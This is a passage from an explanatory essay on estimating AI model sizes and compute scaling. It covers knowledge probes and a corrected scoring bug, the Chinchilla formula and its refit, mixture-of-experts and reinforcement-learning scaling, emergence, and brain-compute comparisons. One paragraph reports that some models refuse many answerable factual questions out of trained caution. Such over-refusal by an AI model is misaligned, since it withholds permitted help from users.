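The choice of starting point could explain most of the difference. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest dense models of 2021, had 530 billion parameters, and growth from there to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 is about 28% a year. But in January 2021 Google researchers had already described the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A series that starts at 1.6 trillion and reaches 2 trillion five years later grows 5% a year. Omdia's rate is therefore compatible with the rest of the record if its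 series starts with the early sparse models. It is not a good guide to the models people used, which grew from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to a reported 1.8 trillion and then probably shrank, in the same few years.

Omdia attributes much of the slowdown to AI agents, which get part of their performance from tools that run on cheap ordinary processors. This may be true of recent models, but agents were not in wide use in 2021, when Omdia's slowdown begins, so they can't have started it.

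### Measuring size by what a model knows

Speed and price reflect a company's hardware and profit margin as well as the size of its model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened, as it could the answer to a sum. It has to have stored the fact, and storage takes parameters.

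The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one piece of their work. Li mostly assigned the questions to tiers by trying them on six models of increasing size. A question that a model with 32 billion parameters could answer, but one with 7.6 billion could not, went into the third tier, for example. He then gave the test to open models of known size and fitted a straight line

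A = α log₁₀ N + β

where A is the model's score and N its total number of parameters. For a closed model, one measures A and solves for N.

The first version, from April 2026, used 89 open models, and its fitted line explained about 92% of the variation in their scores. Thompson reproduces its estimates for closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion) and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5.5 estimate spread quickly online, usually without the interval.

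Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors in the score become large errors in estimated size. In the current version of the test, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points, so one extra point raises the estimated size by about 16%, and ten extra points more than quadruple it. Scoring details that would hardly matter in an ordinary benchmark can therefore change the estimate greatly.

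Two outside researchers reran Li's code and found that it did not match his description. The scoring gave one point for a right answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the hard tiers should have been negative. The code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the text said it didn't. This made small models look better than they were and flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model. The researchers also judged 131 of the questions, about 9%, to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers. Many of these questions were about people who share a name with another researcher.

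With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Most of the change came from the scoring floor. The corrected line fits the open models less well than the original, so 1.5 trillion isn't obviously a better estimate than 9.7 trillion. The researchers presented the new estimate as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, and said they were quite uncertain about GPT-5.5's true size.

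Li accepted the criticism and conceded that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. His revised paper does not penalize wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. It also removes 89 faulty questions and calibrates on 93 open models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because only two of the calibration points are above a trillion parameters and the line beyond them is an extrapolation.

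Refusals cause a different error, because the revised scoring counts "I don't know" as ignorance even when the model has stored the fact but was trained to be cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. The estimates for Anthropic's largest models fall from 1.6 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to refusals rather than to smaller models, and he advises readers to treat the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

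The probes also give weaker evidence than speed and price do for a large fall in size after GPT-4. The first version estimated GPT-4 at 666 billion parameters and GPT-4o at 720 billion. The revised scores imply about 620 billion and 390 billion, which makes GPT-4 1.6 times the size of GPT-4o, whereas Erdil's figures imply nine times. The intervals are wide enough that both methods could be right. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have been sparser than GPT-4, which would have reduced the cost of running it more than the amount it could store. This would be consistent with the results for open mixture-of-experts models, whose scores are better predicted by total parameters than by active parameters.

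### Recall of rare facts has not improved with time

One result that held up in the replication is that, among open models of the same size, newer ones do not recall noticeably more obscure facts than older ones. Li tested this on 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding the release date to the regression. At a given size, the score rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.33, so the true change could easily be zero. The outside researchers found the same result in the first version's data under every variation they tried.

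By contrast, open models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of difficult science questions. Other researchers have estimated that a model's capability per parameter doubles roughly every 3.5 months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores on Li's test would have risen by 1.29 points a month, far above the top of his interval.

At the upper end of the interval, a model could match the recall of one released a year earlier with a little over half the parameters. That gain would be much smaller than the roughly elevenfold yearly gain implied by a doubling every 3.5 months. Better methods have let small models reason like older, larger ones, but a developer who wants a model to know more obscure facts without looking them up still seems to need more parameters.

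### Which claims about size are secure

In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% probability that most of the next generation of models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Grok 3 did, if Musk's figure and the reports about GPT-4 are both correct. For the other models there are only estimates. Li's revised figures put GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 2 to 3 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.1 at about 850 billion, but each interval includes 1.8 trillion, the reported size of GPT-4. A fairer comparison uses the probes' own estimate for GPT-4, which is about a third of the reported number and makes GPT-5 about three times as large as GPT-4. Erdil's prediction was probably right, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

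He also gave a 60% probability that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years, until 2028. So far the prediction looks good, since Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 is a little over twice the one for GPT-5, and Musk's planned size for Grok 5 is twice that of Grok 4.

Agreement between estimates is a poor substitute for disclosure. Thompson had put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters before Musk gave the same number, and he counts this as two successes. But both models have the same base, so they should count as one. He also noted that his estimate of 5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 matched the 5.3 trillion from the knowledge probes. The revised probes give 1.6 trillion, so the two estimates no longer match. His estimates also draw on rumours and private conversations with developers, which others can't check.

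Databases can make uncertain figures look more solid than they are. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts parameter counts from Epoch AI, whose confidence labels cover both model size and training compute. Each label describes the least certain of a model's recorded figures, so a model labelled "Speculative" may have a well-documented parameter count and a poor compute estimate, or the reverse.

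The sizes of open models are known, and it is well established that much smaller models had overtaken the original GPT-4 by the end of 2024. Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters comes directly from a developer and is consistent with the knowledge probes, which give an estimate of about 2 trillion with an upper limit above 6 trillion. The figures of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 and 10 trillion for Claude Mythos are plausible but unconfirmed. People often repeat the Mythos figure as fact, although Anthropic has not published the model's size. "Several trillion" is a reasonable guess for GPT-5.5, but a more precise figure is unjustified.

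Even an exact total parameter count would not be enough to determine how much computation these models need, because they may use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The open models in the table with known sparsity have 23 to 33 times as many total parameters as active ones. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and is similarly sparse, it uses about 140 to 200 billion for each token, roughly as many as GPT-3.

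## What scaling experiments show about the returns to compute

Researchers use scaling experiments to measure how much models improve with more compute. They can't isolate this effect from records of released models' compute and size, because those models also differ in training text and methods. In a scaling experiment, they train many small models of the same design on the same kind of text, vary only the number of parameters and tokens, and fit a curve to the results. They then use the curve to predict how a much larger model would perform.

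Researchers usually measure performance by the loss. They take the probability the model gave to each token in a test text, based on the tokens before it, and average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of about 2. Even the best possible model would have a loss above zero on text that is not fully predictable.

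### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws, so multiplying the scale by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters, for example, cut it by about 5%. The shape of the model hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. For a tenfold increase in compute, they found it best to use 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens.

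Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but each trained on only about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that this was far too little text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

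In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The smallest models had too few parameters to do well and the largest were trained on too little text, so the best size for that budget, where loss was lowest, lay in between. They repeated this for nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and fitted a line through the results. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at almost the same rate, each a little more than threefold for a tenfold increase in compute.

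Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments made to the model at each training step. Developers usually shrink the adjustments towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than the final loss of a shorter run with its own complete schedule. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly at larger scales.

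Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new recipe by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher.

This is where the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget and doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

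### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The reducible loss is the sum of the second term, which is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third, which is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

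Researchers choose the five constants by computer search. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from all 4,500 points on a grid of possible values, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result.

This search went wrong in the original paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points poorly. It also implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which their other two methods supported. The reported confidence interval for one exponent was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

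The original paper contained two mistakes. Its search program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which gave a value so small that the search stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this mistake. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

| Constant | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit | Standard error of the correction |
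|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The corrected formula gives an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, so the correction supports the main conclusion of the Chinchilla paper.

### What a fivefold increase in compute buys

Suppose a developer has 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the training budget for Gopher, and splits it between parameters and tokens to minimize loss. With C = 6ND and the corrected constants, the best model has about 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.33 trillion tokens. The parameter term is then 0.081 and the data term is 0.077. The reducible loss, which is the sum of the unrounded terms, is 0.157, and the total loss is 1.974.

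With the best split, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula shows that both terms of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178)

Five times as much compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 25%, since 5^(−0.178) = 0.75. The developer would train a model with 165 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens, and the reducible loss would fall from 0.157 to 0.118. The total loss would fall by only 2%, from 1.974 to 1.935, because most of it is irreducible.

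The 25% figure is more reliable than the 2% figure or the exact sizes, since it depends only on the exponents. The standard error for E alone is about a fifth of the reducible loss in this example. The fitted values also depend on the choice of training runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares fits to two sets of runs, one in which parameters and tokens rise together and one in which they vary more independently. On Wikipedia text, the fitted value of A was 4.26 million for the first set and 239 for the second.

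The formula itself may not be the best either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. In one test with a limited selection of runs, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two did about equally well with the full set of runs. Distant predictions matter most here because Grok 4's estimated training compute is more than 100,000 times the largest of the nine budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the best model size.

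### Sparse models need more data per active parameter

The Chinchilla experiments used dense models, but most large open models are now mixtures of experts. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained over 280 dense and sparse models and let the constants in the formula depend on the number of experts. In their design, each token goes to one expert, however many there are.

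| Training compute (FLOP) | Experts | Best active parameters | Best number of tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 6 |
| 10²⁰ | 32 | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 10²² | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 5 |
| 10²² | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

For a given compute budget, the best model has fewer active parameters and trains on more text when it has more experts. The extra experts add room to store what the model learns, so it needs less computation per token, which leaves compute for more tokens. The table shows a smaller effect at the larger budget, but that result is extrapolated, because the largest model tested had only 2.7 billion active parameters.

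The dense models in this study do best with about 5 tokens per parameter, not 20, so the rule of 20 does not always hold. Besiroglu and colleagues mention earlier work by DeepSeek that found a lower ratio was best with higher-quality data, which may partly explain the difference.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same trend. At all five budgets it tested, greater sparsity raised the best total number of parameters, lowered the best active number and reduced the loss. But sparser models need more memory. By the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues, a developer with one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory should use a model with 16 experts at 10²² FLOP, but a dense model at 10²⁴ FLOP.

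How much this matters in the long run depends on whether sparsity changes the exponents or only the constants. Changing the constants is equivalent to having a fixed multiple of the compute, while changing the exponents would make every later increase in compute more valuable. The theoretical analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants. The formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues allows both to change, so the question is unsettled.

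### Returns to reinforcement learning

Much of the recent growth in training compute has gone into reinforcement learning, and the pretraining formulas may not apply to it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves, while the text used in pretraining stays the same.

The largest public experiment is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held back another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the researchers recorded the share it got right. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these pass rates:

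R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours.

The researchers used over 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to compare training methods. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain well above the 0.02 margin of error. Letting the model write longer attempts also raised the ceiling, though it slowed progress at first. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning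 compute. The ceiling therefore depends on both the model and the method, and a developer who reaches it can still improve results by changing either.

Other researchers have fitted different curves. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of problems a model gets wrong follows a power law. Larger models learned faster for the same compute, but the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. In chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points to the pass rate. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two video games, using small networks that were not language models. Each tenfold increase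 added 224 to 241 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, the agent with ten times the compute would get the higher score in about 80% of games.

An S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute can both fit the same results, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, and the two were nearly identical over the range used for fitting. When the researchers then nearly doubled the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

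| Study | Task | Models | Range of the test | Best description of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Mathematics | 8 billion parameters, and a larger mixture of experts | Fitted to 50,000 chip-hours, checked to 100,000 | S-curve with a ceiling |
| Tan and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Fitted up to 32 billion parameters, checked at 72 billion | Power law in the error |
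| Shen and colleagues | Chess puzzles | 20 to 680 million parameters | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP | Equal gain per tenfold increase |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics and code | 14 billion parameters | Fitted to 200 steps, checked to 350 | Depends on the training problems |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two video games | Small image-processing networks | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Equal Elo gain per tenfold increase |

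All of these experiments are small by the standards of leading developers. Even if the chips ran at full speed, 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware would be about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The forecasts for language models have also been checked over only about a doubling of compute. Zheng and colleagues forecast successfully at up to 100 times the compute, but they doubt that such laws exist for every environment. In one of their games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

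The returns to reinforcement learning also depend on the pretraining before it. Shen and colleagues trained chess models from scratch to vary both stages. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster. In their fitted model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the total budget grew. They found the same link with pretraining in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Developers therefore probably can't replace pretraining with reinforcement learning, though it makes sense to use a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning as the total grows.

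The gains can also be narrow, so a smooth curve for one subject is weak evidence about general ability. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved results on unseen mathematics problems but barely helped with code or science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that the same training data helped one model and harmed another on many tasks outside mathematics.

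### How far inference can replace training

A developer can also spend more compute each time someone uses the model, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average therefore has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

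Cheng and colleagues measured this on BoxNet, a reasoning task. Before reinforcement learning, their model solved 3.8% of problems with one attempt and 34.0% with 1,024. Afterwards, it solved 9.9% with one attempt and 51.0% with 1,024. On this task, the original model solved more problems with 1,024 attempts than the trained model did with one.

On most mathematics tests, reinforcement learning improved the result when the model had one attempt but worsened it when the model had 1,024. The trained model used its most common strategies more often and used fewer strategies overall. In these cases, reinforcement learning seems to do during training some of the work that repeated attempts would otherwise do when the model is used. This saves compute overall if the model is used heavily, because the training is done only once.

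In the worked example, training the larger model takes five times as much compute as training the smaller one, an extra 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each attempt at a question is 10,000 tokens long, ten attempts with the smaller model use 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more than one attempt with the larger. Making ten attempts with the smaller model therefore uses less compute in total until it has answered about 200 million questions. Whether those ten attempts are as good as one from the larger model depends on the task.

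Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A computer can run tests on a program or check a formal proof, but it can't as easily choose the best of a thousand business plans. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the reliability of the checker and the time users have to wait among the limits on this kind of scaling. Longer reasoning avoids the need to choose between answers. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which longer reasoning and more varied attempts during training both contributed to better results.

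Training also determines how much a model gains from extra inference. If the model's chance of success is zero, no number of attempts will help. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning hardly improved the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle in 16 attempts, and further pretraining often improved it more. The evidence supports using extra inference in place of some reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but gives much weaker support for using it in place of pretraining.

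### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The loss falls smoothly, but users care about whether the model can do a particular task, and that may change abruptly. Wei and colleagues made this case in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. On these tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly.

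Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and an answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, will get 0.1% of the answers right. At 80% per digit, it gets 11% right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. Accuracy per digit may have risen steadily with scale, while the score for whole answers stayed near zero and then shot up. Giving credit for each correct digit would remove the jump.

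This is a good explanation of why a graph can look abrupt, but the change can still be important. A sum with eight of its ten digits right is no use to an accountant. The strict score may be the right one for someone who wants to know when a model will become useful or dangerous. Schaeffer's point is most helpful for forecasting, because researchers might see an ability coming if they measured partial progress.

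According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), later work by Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. This challenged the idea that the choice of score fully explains emergence. Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition fits the evidence on compute-optimal training better than one based on size, since a small model trained on plenty of data can have a lower loss than a larger one.

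Researchers can convert a threshold in the loss into a threshold in compute. If an ability appears at a loss of 1.95, the model in the worked example, with a loss of 1.974, would need about 2.6 times as much compute to reach it, by the corrected formula. However, researchers learn where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it, so they can use the scaling law to predict the next model's loss but not which abilities it will have.

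Models can also change suddenly during a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt transition after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes discontinuities in much smaller models than those that started the debate. These results show that a model can learn something abruptly during training, but they aren't direct evidence that abilities appear suddenly as developers build larger models.

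Experiments from 2026 gave mixed results. In the video games studied by Zheng and colleagues, the average score was too uneven to extrapolate, but the same agents' Elo rating rose predictably, which broadly fits Schaeffer's argument. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on hard puzzles sometimes moved a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. If researchers sample only a few answers, a model that gives the correct move a low probability looks unable to find it, so part of the surprise may again come from the measurement.

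Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use the word for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train for, whether or not it appeared suddenly. It also describes another explanation of the jumps, that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt. Most plausibly, many of the famous jumps were partly caused by how the tests were scored, and some thresholds are real. In both cases, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until it is nearly complete if nobody is measuring its components.

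### Do the curves show success or failure?

The philosopher Toby Ord has emphasised that each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. In the worked example, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, and halving it again takes another 49 times, or about 2,400 times the original amount. Under the older formula from Kaplan and colleagues, which has no irreducible term, halving the total loss takes about a million times as much compute.

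The usual reply is that small falls in loss have produced large gains in useful ability. Gopher and Chinchilla are a good test because they were trained with about the same compute. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. But Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU and beat Gopher on a wide range of other tasks. Most of the hard predictions, such as the next line of a proof, may fall in the last few hundredths of the loss, while most of the loss is unavoidable uncertainty about wording.

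Ord's arithmetic is right about the cost of reducing loss, but whether the improvement is worth the money depends on what people can do with the better model. Both sides can therefore accept the same curve. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says scaling laws are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, not because of the size of their exponents. A developer who can predict the result of a huge training run from cheap experiments takes much less risk, even if the returns are poor.

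The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that scaling is becoming a less effective way to improve AI. There is some support for this. By the end of 2024, models with less than a tenth of GPT-4's reported parameters had overtaken it, and in the reinforcement learning experiments, a better method raised the performance ceiling without using more compute. But these results mainly show that methods improved, and they don't show that a larger run with the same improved methods would have gained less than the scaling curve predicts.

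A pretraining run whose loss was clearly higher than predicted would be stronger evidence for Hooker's view. Developers would know if this had happened, but they rarely publish the loss of their largest models alongside a forecast. The closest public evidence is the ceilings in reinforcement learning, but these apply to fixed models and methods. Her view is more convincing as a claim that developers should often prioritize methods over compute when deciding where to put additional effort.

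The pace of compute growth matters on either reading. If ability rises by the same amount each time compute grows by a given factor, then fivefold yearly growth produces steady, not accelerating, progress. If growth slowed to the 2.4× a year that more and faster chips alone would have provided, each year would bring only a little over half as much progress, unless better methods made up the difference.

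## Estimates that set models beside the human brain

Forecasters have estimated how much computation a human brain does to help judge whether a training run is large by human standards. Scaling curves can't show this because they compare models only with other models. The figure forecasters use most comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

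Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any estimate of their computation in floating-point operations requires a conversion. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the exact timing of a signal and the surrounding chemicals can matter to a neuron, and that chance plays some part, but it still adopts Carlsmith's figure.

### How Carlsmith reached his estimate

Carlsmith put most weight on counting signals. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimated that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second.

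The simplest model of a spike arriving at a synapse adds the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage, which takes 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP, which leaves some margin above a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how the effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. Across all the brain's synapses, this comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Working out whether each neuron fires also takes computation, and allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each of 10¹¹ neurons gives the same range. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within this range too, though he is less sure of that.

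Estimates of the brain's computation depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, but one calculation from the brain's energy use suggests that even 1.8 per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. A high assumed rate probably also explains why *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It uses 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron could fire given the time it needs to recover after each spike. At one spike per second, the same formula gives 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

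Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's middle case adds two assumptions that he admits he more or less made up: that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP per second, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing 10¹² by those shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

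Physics provides a rough upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer with that power supply could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The limit isn't airtight, because the brain may not work by operations that resemble FLOP. Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives these ranges:

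| Method | Basis | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Spikes, synapses and models of neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Function | Retina, assuming it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Function | Retina, from neural networks that predict its signals | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Function | Visual cortex, from image classifiers | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | 20 watts and the energy cost of erasing bits | At most 7 × 10²¹ |
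| Communication | Signal traffic in the brain and in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

None of this evidence is strong. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have tended to give low estimates.

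Later writers have revised his estimate both up and down. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second because the brain is very efficient, and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that 10¹⁴ is a conservative upper bound, and that one gaming graphics card can do about that much. A commenter accepted the spike count but objected that the operations are very sparse. Graphics cards are fastest on dense blocks of arithmetic, so a card would probably run a brain-like network well below its advertised speed.

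### A lifetime of computation

To compare the brain with training compute, we have to multiply its estimated FLOP per second by a length of time. A person of almost 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second their brain would have done 10²⁴ FLOP. By the age of 18, it would have done 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as the compute used to train Chinchilla.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes, if the brain does 10¹³ FLOP per second | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
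|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 31 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | 21 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

On the central estimate, training GPT-3 took about a third of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, training GPT-4 took 21 times that lifetime total, and training Grok 4 took 500 times. Grok 4's training compute exceeds one lifetime's computation even at the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain.

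That range spans a factor of 10,000. At fivefold yearly growth, training compute increases by that factor in 5.7 years (log 10,000 ÷ log 5). Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year gives 5.1 to 6.6 years. At the rate before 2010, when compute doubled about every 20 months, the same increase would have taken 22 years.

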